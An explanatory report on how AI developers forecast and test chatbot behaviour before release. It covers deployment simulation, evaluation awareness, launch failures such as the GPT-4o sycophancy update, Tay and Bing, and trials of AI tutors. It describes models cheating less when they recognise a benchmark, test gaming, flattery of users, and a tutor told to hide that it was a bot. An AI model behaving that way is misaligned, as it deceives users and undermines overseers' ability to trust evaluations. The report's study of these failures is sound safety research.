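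A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested when no one asks. So the team also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. GPT-5.2 made such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The third measure was metagaming, which is any reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader might want. It occurred in 62% to 76% of alignment test runs and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

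These comparisons used GPT-5.2 to continue its own past conversations. In a real forecast, the candidate model continues conversations containing an older model's replies, and the change of style might allow it to detect the simulation.

The detector often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. An AI tutor receives almost only school assignments, so its model may also mistake ordinary lessons for tests.

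*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Giving it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. Some safety tests may therefore make a model look worse than it is, because the model misunderstands what the testers want.

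A quick experiment on Anthropic's models suggests that test results can also look too good when a model knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

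Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs of evaluation awareness that reviewers linked to a particular choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it found signs in its pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

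### Replaying work that involves tools

An ordinary chat is mostly text, so the earlier turns contain nearly everything an unreleased model needs to continue it. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files may have changed since the original conversation. The developer also can't safely give an unreleased model access to live systems, because the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict.

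Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model had access to the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services.

To measure realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the additional resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The imitator was also GPT-5.4, and the team had refined both sets of instructions over eight rounds, so a different judge might detect differences that this one missed. The original record also helps less when the candidate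 model approaches the task in a new way, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

### Testing with public conversations

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's forecasts because they can't read ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations, held between April 2023 and May 2024, from volunteers who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to share their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use.

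The WildChat conversations were two or three years old but surprisingly useful. Rates measured with them had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one, although none of the old conversations contained that behaviour. Individual forecasts could still be far off, and the margin of error had to allow for a factor of 11 in either direction to include 95% of the real rates.

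In the main paper, which used three of the five models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use such results to decide what to investigate, but would need better evidence to say which of two similar models is safer.

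WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with tools and long tasks than for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. These short exchanges provide little evidence about half-hour sessions in which a pupil works through a problem with a tutor.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident answer gives no sign of doubts expressed in the chain of thought.

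Sheahan and Carroll also used the public WildChat conversations to compare companies, collecting replies from 15 models made by four companies and asking GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. The two rankings of those 11 models almost matched, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Petri targets serious faults such as deception and resistance to oversight, so the WildChat results might reflect a general tendency that also affects those faults. Sheahan and Carroll also give a less favourable explanation, that common faults such as invented facts may largely determine both rankings. GPT-5.4 may have favoured models from its own developer, OpenAI, although replacing it with OpenAI's older o3 barely changed the order.

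### What replayed conversations leave out

Deployment simulation generates only the model's next reply, so it does not show how the user would react or how the model would then respond. Simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve Williams and colleagues' forecasts in preliminary experiments, so stopping after one reply may lose little accuracy for their 20 behaviours. It is riskier for behaviour that builds up between a particular model and user, as when a tutor gives way to a pupil's repeated requests. The prefix may contain several such requests, but the pupil made them in response to the old tutor. A new tutor might have prevented them by giving better hints, or encouraged more by giving in sooner.

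The forecasts for ChatGPT also leave out part of its use. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic through the API, which other companies use to build their own products. Many AI tutors run on APIs like this one, and pupils often attach photographs of worksheets, so the published rates are a poor guide to AI tutors or to conversations with attached photographs.

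New features are harder to forecast because old conversations can't show how people would use them. If an AI tutor gains a voice mode, for example, replaying typed lessons won't show whether pupils speak to it more personally than they write. A developer could rerun the simulation on new conversations a few weeks after launch, but people would already be using the feature by then.

The method is also likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI puts its practical limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and adjusting the estimated rates to account for this, but that works only if some existing conversations can provoke the failure. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming and targeted tests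 alongside the simulation.

The forecasts also depend on the grader. The same grader labels simulated and real replies, so a fault it consistently overlooks will be missing from both, and the forecast will look accurate. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but these can detect several of the misaligned behaviours only if the model's chain of thought accurately reflects its intentions. If future models' chains of thought reveal less, the measured rate could fall even though the behaviour remained as common.

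### Invented customers at a bank

Developers of customer service chatbots have tried a different kind of forecast, running whole conversations with simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests chatbots that help customers with their bank cards. Snowglobe, a commercial program whose maker employs two of the co-authors, simulates customers who have different aims and ways of writing and who respond to what the chatbot says. When the chatbot calls a tool, for example to check a delivery, Snowglobe supplies an invented but consistent result.

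Simulating customers captures the exchange between user and model that OpenAI's method leaves out, and a company can do it before it has any real conversations to replay. At Nubank, however, the simulated customers talked too much. Only 22.4% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a whole conversation, compared with 89.0% of real customers, and 55.0% sent at least six messages, compared with 24.0%. Seven experts read a mixture of 50 real and 50 simulated conversations and correctly identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones.

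Nubank checked the simulation against four versions of a card delivery chatbot that it had already released, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each. Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two, and the correlation between simulated and real failure scores was 0.74. With only four versions, a random ordering would do at least this well one time in six. A simpler simulator, in which a language model played the customer without Snowglobe's planning, ranked the best version last, so a company relying on it could have withdrawn its best chatbot.

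Nubank uses the simulation to choose candidates for live A/B tests, not to forecast exact rates. For its newer card management chatbot, it compared how often five versions unnecessarily transferred customers to a human. The rate was 22.4% for the starting version, 34.0% for two revisions, and 16.0%, the lowest, for the version Nubank chose. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old card delivery chatbot. Customer satisfaction also rose sharply. But the new chatbot handled more kinds of request than the old one, so the improvement does not show how much the simulation contributed.

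The simulation also exposed particular weaknesses. Nubank tried 29 configurations of cheaper, openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The version of Qwen3.5 it selected failed to retrieve information properly in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. Engineers revised its instructions before any customer used it. In the later live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

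Alcobaça and colleagues report live results only for candidates that had passed the simulation, so their results don't show how many good candidates it rejected. The simulation also used invented tool results, so it didn't test the bank's real systems. A chatbot could pass every simulated conversation and still fail when a real delivery record was slow to load or out of date.

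## Case reports of launches that went wrong

A case report describes a single failed launch and is usually written by the company itself, a journalist or a consumer group. It can trace the failure to a test that didn't detect it or a decision to discount a warning, whereas forecasts and simulations estimate how often a product will misbehave.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and work better across many tasks. In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI concluded that the changes to feedback, memory and data had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal.

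An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.4, while a signal based on users' reactions scores them at 0.3 and 0.7. The main signal starts with all the weight, and two teams each propose moving a fifth of it to the signal based on users' reactions. With either change alone, the honest reply scores 0.54 and the flattering one 0.46, so training still favours the honest reply. With both changes, the honest reply scores 0.48 and the flattering one 0.52, so training starts to favour the flattering one. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

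OpenAI tested the combined model, and the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour. The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on users' thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test. In its first statement, OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

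OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but no launch test tracked it. The hands-on testers did not name it either, and some of the experts among them were more worried about a change in tone and style. Managers launched the update despite some testers' vague sense that something was wrong.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, read OpenAI's longer account and thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the hands-on testers. That is a fair reading, though it relies on hindsight. Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless. A developer would need to know how often their unease had been a false alarm to decide how much weight to give it, and OpenAI's account covers only one case, in which their concern was justified.

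OpenAI released and withdrew the update in less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout, which it completed on Friday 25 April.
- Over the next two days, staff watched early use, internal signals and users' comments.
- By Sunday 27 April, they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem.
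- On Monday 28 April, they began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update rolled out in only a day or so, which gave OpenAI little time to learn from the first users before the rest had it. The flattery was discovered quickly, which suggests it was common. Finding a rare fault might have taken an enormous test, but a few hundred suitable prompts would probably have exposed this one.

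### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

OpenAI's two statements contain about a dozen promises. The table lists the main ones that outsiders can at least partly check against what the company has published since.

| Promise in 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Add tests for sycophancy to the launch review | In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, which suggests that it had begun to measure the behaviour |
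| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch | In 2026, GPT-6 Astra had to pass "blocking" alignment tests before employees could use it, but these covered keeping to instructions and limits, not personality |
| Improve offline evaluations | OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests in October 2025, and had added deployment simulation and adaptive long conversations by September 2026 |
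| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | In October 2026, OpenAI published a safety report with its updates to two smaller models |

The evidence that OpenAI improved its tests is fairly good, although nearly all of it comes from OpenAI. The company reported in an August 2025 statement that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o.

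Other promises are harder to check. OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase only for "some cases", so a launch without one would not break the promise. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. This is probably the most direct remedy for what went wrong in training, but outsiders can't see how OpenAI weights feedback. They also can't easily tell whether a tester's unease would now stop a launch, because a blocked launch leaves them nothing to examine.

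### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter in March 2016. The company already ran a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users, and wanted to see whether a similar one would work in a very different culture. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016) reports that the company built filters, ran studies with varied groups of users, and stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions. Microsoft then chose Twitter because it expected Tay to improve by interacting with many more people.

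A group of users found a weakness in Microsoft's chatbot Tay and got it to post abuse. The journalist Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, recalled that Tay used a racial slur and called feminism a "cancer". Microsoft took Tay offline less than a day after launch.

Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse of Tay, but it admitted a "critical oversight" in not preparing for this specific attack. Its statement did not describe the weakness, so it only loosely supports the common claim that Tay learned bad behaviour from its users. Users may have changed what Tay had learned, or they may have found a way to make it repeat their words. A developer would need different safeguards for each problem.

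### Bing Chat and the five-turn limit

Microsoft did a much fuller review before it launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing in 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the two companies began red teaming the model in the late summer of 2022. A team with varied expertise then attacked the finished product over many rounds, while other testers looked for weaknesses without trying to abuse it. Microsoft also built a test in which a program simulated the user, following templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and GPT-4 labelled the results. In February 2023, Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group from a waiting list.

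The Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was "not happily married" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* linked strange conversations like this to sessions of 15 or more questions. The company suggested that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Some people had talked to it for two hours, and others used it for "social entertainment", which Microsoft had not fully envisioned for a search engine.

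The serious fault would have been hard to detect from ratings, since users gave a thumbs-up to 71% of the AI-powered answers in the same week. GPT-4o also had a serious fault despite broad approval.

To keep conversations short, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day on 17 February, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reports that most people found their answer within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Sessions that reached 15 questions must have been at least as common, so the fault could affect a small share of conversations but, in a popular product, a large number of them.

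The limit worked without any change to the model's weights, but it also prevented conversations that people valued, and many asked for longer chats. Microsoft gradually raised the limits to ten exchanges per session and 120 a day by 8 March, according to Digital Trends.

When Microsoft began to relax its limits on chat sessions, it wrote that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. This is only part of the explanation, because users had already warned the company. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, according to Fortune, a user wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis reported that the customer service representative who replied did not seem to know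 which product the users meant.

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, at first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later accepted that his team had apparently missed some cases. The complaint came almost three months before the limits, so Microsoft had a chance to find the fault before the public preview, but the people deciding on the launch did not know about the complaint. Microsoft needed a way for forum complaints to reach the launch review, which more tests would not have provided.

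### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update to the surrounding software at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that Grok then drew on users' existing posts, including extremist ones.

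The faulty code was live for 16 hours. xAI stopped Grok's public replies, removed the code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

Old instructions may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025) pointed out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk gave another reason, that Grok had been too compliant with users. Outsiders can't determine how much each contributed without running the same model with and without each change.

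All three explanations concern Grok's input or how readily it complied, and the fault xAI described could arise without retraining the model. A developer that runs a full launch review only for new models would miss such a fault. Even a small edit to the instructions can change every reply a product gives, so each edit needs its own tests before release.

### The FoloToy bear

Kumma was a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Chinese company FoloToy and run by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025, researchers at the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published a test of it in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). They bought four AI toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth would not stay connected to the internet. They asked each toy about sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in longer conversations of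 ten minutes to an hour.

Early on, all three toys tended to avoid the question or refer the user to an adult, although Kumma often gave some information first. In longer talks the toys differed:

- Kumma became sexually explicit. It went into increasing detail and introduced sexual subjects that the researchers had not mentioned.
- Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot, kept to its limits. It was willing to talk about Norse warriors but not about weapons.
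- Miko 3, a small robot, remembered little or nothing from one question to the next. This made it duller company but gave a conversation fewer ways to drift.

This is reasonable evidence that a short test could have missed Kumma's worst behaviour. Conversation length may not have been the cause, because the researchers also became more persistent as some conversations went on. The toys also had different models, instructions and filters, so comparing them can't show which safeguard made the difference. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask some of their questions in the same way, and that the toys sometimes answered the same question differently. They described their results as a sample of replies, not a failure rate.

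Responsibility for testing the bear was also split between companies. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it let other companies use its models in products for them. It told PIRG that its policies required those companies to keep minors safe and that it offered tools for detecting harmful content. PIRG could not establish whether toymakers had to use the tools. Finding out how GPT-4o would behave inside a teddy bear with another company's instructions required testing the finished toy, because OpenAI's review of the model could not show this.

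A day after the findings became public, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which stopped selling Kumma for a time, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Combs (2025) reported that FoloToy changed the bear after an internal safety audit. By December it was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer discussed sexual practices or explained how to light matches. The retest showed that FoloToy had fixed the faults PIRG had published, but a product can pass such a retest and still have similar faults that nobody has tried to provoke.

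### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

On 26 August 2025, three months before the report on Kumma, OpenAI published a statement acknowledging the same weakness in ChatGPT, whose safeguards could fail after many messages even if the chatbot had correctly suggested a crisis line at first. The statement followed what OpenAI called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises.

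OpenAI identified two other gaps in the statement. The programs that block harmful replies sometimes rated a conversation as less serious than it was, and ChatGPT could fail to recognise forms of distress other than suicidal thoughts. OpenAI gave the example of a person who had not slept for two nights, felt invincible and said they could drive around the clock. The model might treat this as playful and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions.

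OpenAI said it had learned of the problem with long conversations "over time", without giving a date. The general problem had been public since at least February 2023, when Microsoft said that long sessions could make Bing lose its intended tone. Bing ran on OpenAI's technology, so this was a good reason to test safeguards in long conversations before 2025. It did not prove that the safeguards would fail, because losing the intended tone is a milder failure than giving unsafe advice to someone in crisis.

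Later in 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, a figure cited by The Decoder. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, intended to help the chatbot recognise danger that emerges gradually through cues that may mean little individually.

### What US states allege about testing

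Several US states allege that OpenAI should have found such problems before release, but they have yet to prove this in court.

Florida sued first, in June 2026. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state claims that OpenAI rushed the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff. These claims concern the model's original launch in May 2024, not the sycophantic update a year later.

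On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they also claim that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT's safety testing was adequate. In November, California also accused the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

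The eight states' complaints are closer to one set of claims than to eight independent investigations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states had filed separately but shared the same lawyers and used large identical passages. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people led the industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune noted that all the incidents in the complaints might predate it.

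If the cases go to trial, the evidence may be the most useful result for understanding launch reviews. A harm can be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it. Internal messages and test results could show whether OpenAI's staff had failed to imagine a harm, had never measured it, or had known about it when the company released the product.

### How the cases compare

The table describes the five product failures using the three meanings of "unforeseen": nobody imagined the behaviour, nobody measured it, or someone noticed it but the launch went ahead.

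| Case | Route of change | What the review had seen | Meaning of "unforeseen" | Who noticed | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Contact with hostile users | Good results from user studies and stress tests | Nobody imagined this particular attack | Twitter users | Less than a day |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Long conversations and new uses | Results of red teaming and stress tests, but apparently not the complaints from India | Not measured in long sessions; a warning did not reach managers | Testers in India, then preview users | About ten days from the start of the preview; almost three months from the first known complaint |
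| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A model update, trained partly on user feedback | Good scores and ratings, and some testers' unease | Not measured; managers discounted a warning | OpenAI staff, partly from users' comments | About two days from full release to the first fix, and four to the complete rollback |
| Grok, July 2025 | Changed instructions | Unknown | Unknown | X users | 16 hours |
| Kumma, November 2025 | Long conversations | Unknown | A known type of failure; unknown whether FoloToy tested for it | PIRG researchers | A day from publication to OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy; unknown from first sale |

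A failure of imagination is the main explanation only for Tay, and even there Microsoft had expected some kind of abuse. For Bing and GPT-4o, the companies had people who sensed or reported that something was wrong, so better brainstorming would have helped little.

However, five cases can't show how often launch reviews fail. When a review stops a harmful release, the public usually hears nothing, so there is no count of successes. The cases also over-represent faults that are easy to see. Anyone could read Tay's and Grok's posts, and users could share screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery. The short correction times in the table come from faults conspicuous enough to become news, so they don't show that companies usually correct faults quickly.

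Companies also write much of the record themselves. OpenAI did not mention the uneasy testers until its second statement on GPT-4o. Parakhin's first remarks about Bing were wrong. Microsoft called the abuse of Tay a coordinated attack, which puts some of the blame on others, though it also took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. Embarrassing admissions, such as OpenAI's statement that it had discounted its testers, are more credible because the company had little reason to invent them, but outsiders can't tell what else the company left out.

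The causes are also uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and could have checked it by retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' approval in laboratory experiments. Their results make OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but the experiments used other models, so they can't confirm what happened in OpenAI's.

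### The dispute over learning from release

Developers have argued since Tay that some faults appear only in public use. In 2016 Microsoft wrote that it could not fully predict how people would misuse a chatbot "without learning from mistakes". In 2023 it argued that the work on Bing "can't be done solely in the lab". OpenAI said of GPT-4o that it could test extensively for known severe risks, but that real use helped it spot subtler changes in tone or style. xAI thanked X's millions of users for helping it identify the problem with Grok quickly, in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

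The argument has force because no affordable test is large enough to find very rare faults, and a new product can change what people do with it. Microsoft's staff could hardly have learned from a fixed set of prompts that people would spend two hours talking to a search engine for company. A limited preview also exposes fewer people than a full launch, and Microsoft said it ran one to find unusual uses.

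Critics reply that the developer learns and earns revenue while users are harmed. Idaho claims in its complaint, quoted by Fortune, that OpenAI's revenues "have come at great cost to the public". Murray and colleagues object most strongly to testing on children. The musician Grimes, who promotes Curio's toys, had said the first children to play with them would be like "AI researchers". Murray and colleagues called the toys an experiment on children, with long-term effects that nobody yet knows.

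Much of the disagreement depends on whether a developer could have found the fault more safely. PIRG found Kumma's fault with a few adult researchers and conversations of up to an hour, so FoloToy could have found it without having children use the bear. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery, which its own rules already discouraged. The need to learn from release is a weak defence in these two cases. It is a stronger defence for Bing's unexpected uses, but not for the hostile replies that testers in India had already reported.

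Launches also differ in how many people take the risk and whether they have agreed to it. People on Bing's waiting list had at least asked to try an unfinished product. The GPT-4o update reached all of ChatGPT's users in about a day, without an announcement. OpenAI's promised alpha phase would move some of this risk to volunteers. But volunteers who enjoy testing new chatbots may use them differently from a lonely teenager or someone in a crisis, so an alpha phase without problems would be only limited evidence that a product was safe for more vulnerable users.

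The lessons from releasing a product also justify less harm if only one company learns them. Microsoft published its finding about long sessions in February 2023, yet in November 2025 a children's toy still failed in the same general way. Matsakis thought that companies did not have to withdraw a chatbot every time it misbehaved, but that they should disclose much more about its faults and how they had built it. Microsoft, for example, did not initially reveal that it had tested its chatbot in India. She also cited the ethics consultant Reid Blackman, who doubted that companies would voluntarily make expensive sacrifices for safety and argued that only new laws would make them.

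## Trials and field studies of AI tutors

Case reports begin with a failure that somebody noticed, but pupils may ignore an AI tutor, or learn less with it than they would have alone, without anyone noticing. To detect this, researchers have to study real pupils and, ideally, compare them with similar pupils who had different help. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign pupils to different kinds of help at random, so any later difference between the groups is most likely due to the help.

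### LearnLM on Eedi

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of Google's teaching model LearnLM on Eedi, a British platform for school mathematics. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. When pupils in the control group got the first question of a unit wrong, Eedi showed them a pre-written hint. The other 74 pupils got a chat with a tutor instead. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages alone or LearnLM would draft them. In the LearnLM chats, one of 17 experienced tutors approved, edited or rewrote every draft before the pupil saw it.

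LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 76.4% of them unchanged or after editing one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. They found no harmful content and only five errors. One was a wrong highest common factor, one was a stray piece of Chinese text, and the other three were misstatements of the pupil's answer or a detail of the problem.

By the rule of three, finding no harmful drafts among 3,617 puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful drafts at about 0.08%, or one in 1,200. The true limit is higher. After the trial, the tutors systematically reviewed only the 926 drafts they had changed. The other 2,691 had only the original check, by a tutor who might have been supervising several chats at once, so any error the tutor approved would probably have gone unnoticed. The rule also assumes that drafts are independent, and messages from the same chat are not. The drafts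 came from at least 467 chats, and counting chats instead of messages raises the limit to about 0.6%. Counting the 74 pupils raises it to about 4%.

The tutors' edits showed a more common problem, which was that LearnLM often kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. It had been instructed to teach by asking questions. Tutors made 44.3% of their edits to adjust the pace of the conversation, which amounts to about one in nine of all drafts. All five tutors whom the researchers interviewed mentioned the problem. One described a typical pupil replying "Can I go now?" when asked yet another question about how they had found the right answer.

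Eedi had partly foreseen this. It instructed LearnLM to let pupils go if they asked, but also allowed it to "dig deeper" after a correct answer in case the pupil had guessed. A test that graded single drafts for teaching quality could easily have rewarded the extra question. In the SafeTutors experiments, simulated pupils pushed AI tutors into revealing too much, whereas Eedi's human tutors often had to give an answer or end a chat that LearnLM would have prolonged.

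The instructions also told LearnLM not to reveal that it was a bot, and suggested reminding rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. Google's tests of the earlier LearnLM-Tutor had counted pretending to be human as a failure. On Eedi, a real person did approve every message, and pupils had learned during the consent process that their tutors might use AI. Without a supervising tutor, the same instructions would have made LearnLM deceive children. Google could not have found this problem by testing its model alone, because the instructions were part of Eedi's product.

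After a chat with a human tutor, 91.2% of pupils corrected their mistake at the next attempt, compared with 93.0% after a chat with LearnLM and its supervisor and 65.4% after a written hint. Pupils then answered the first question on the next topic correctly 60.7% of the time after a human tutor, 66.2% after LearnLM and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors on that question is uncertain, with a 95% range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. It is much clearer that both kinds of chat helped pupils correct mistakes more often than written hints did. These results are for LearnLM and an expert tutor working together, so they don't show how pupils would have done with LearnLM's unedited drafts.

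### Practice with GPT-4 and exams without it

A pupil who does well with a tutor's help may still be unable to work alone. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand pupils took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam without computers or books. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

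The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice:

- The control classes had only their notes and textbook.
- The second group used GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. Its instructions contained the problem and told the model to help the pupil solve it.
- The third group used GPT Tutor, built on the same GPT-4 model. Its instructions also contained the correct solution and the mistakes that teachers expected, and told the model to give hints without revealing the full answer.

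The table shows the average marks in the control classes, as a share of full marks, and the estimated difference that each program made.

| | Control classes | Effect of GPT Base | Effect of GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the program | 0.284 | +0.137 (48% higher) | +0.361 (127% higher) |
| Exam, without it | 0.321 | −0.054 (17% lower) | −0.004 (no significant difference) |

The standard error implies a 95% range for the exam loss from about 3% to 30%. For GPT Tutor, the range runs from about 9% lower to 7% higher, so the trial does not rule out a modest harm or benefit. It does show that pupils can make large gains during practice and still do no better on the exam.

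GPT Base's accuracy in maths was low by current standards. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils did worse in practice on the problems it tended to get wrong. But its errors of reasoning had no clear effect on pupils' marks on the matching exam problems, which suggests that being misled was not the main reason they did worse in the exam. Pupils seem to have copied its answers. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and errors of arithmetic, which they should have been able to spot, lowered their practice marks about as much as errors of reasoning did.

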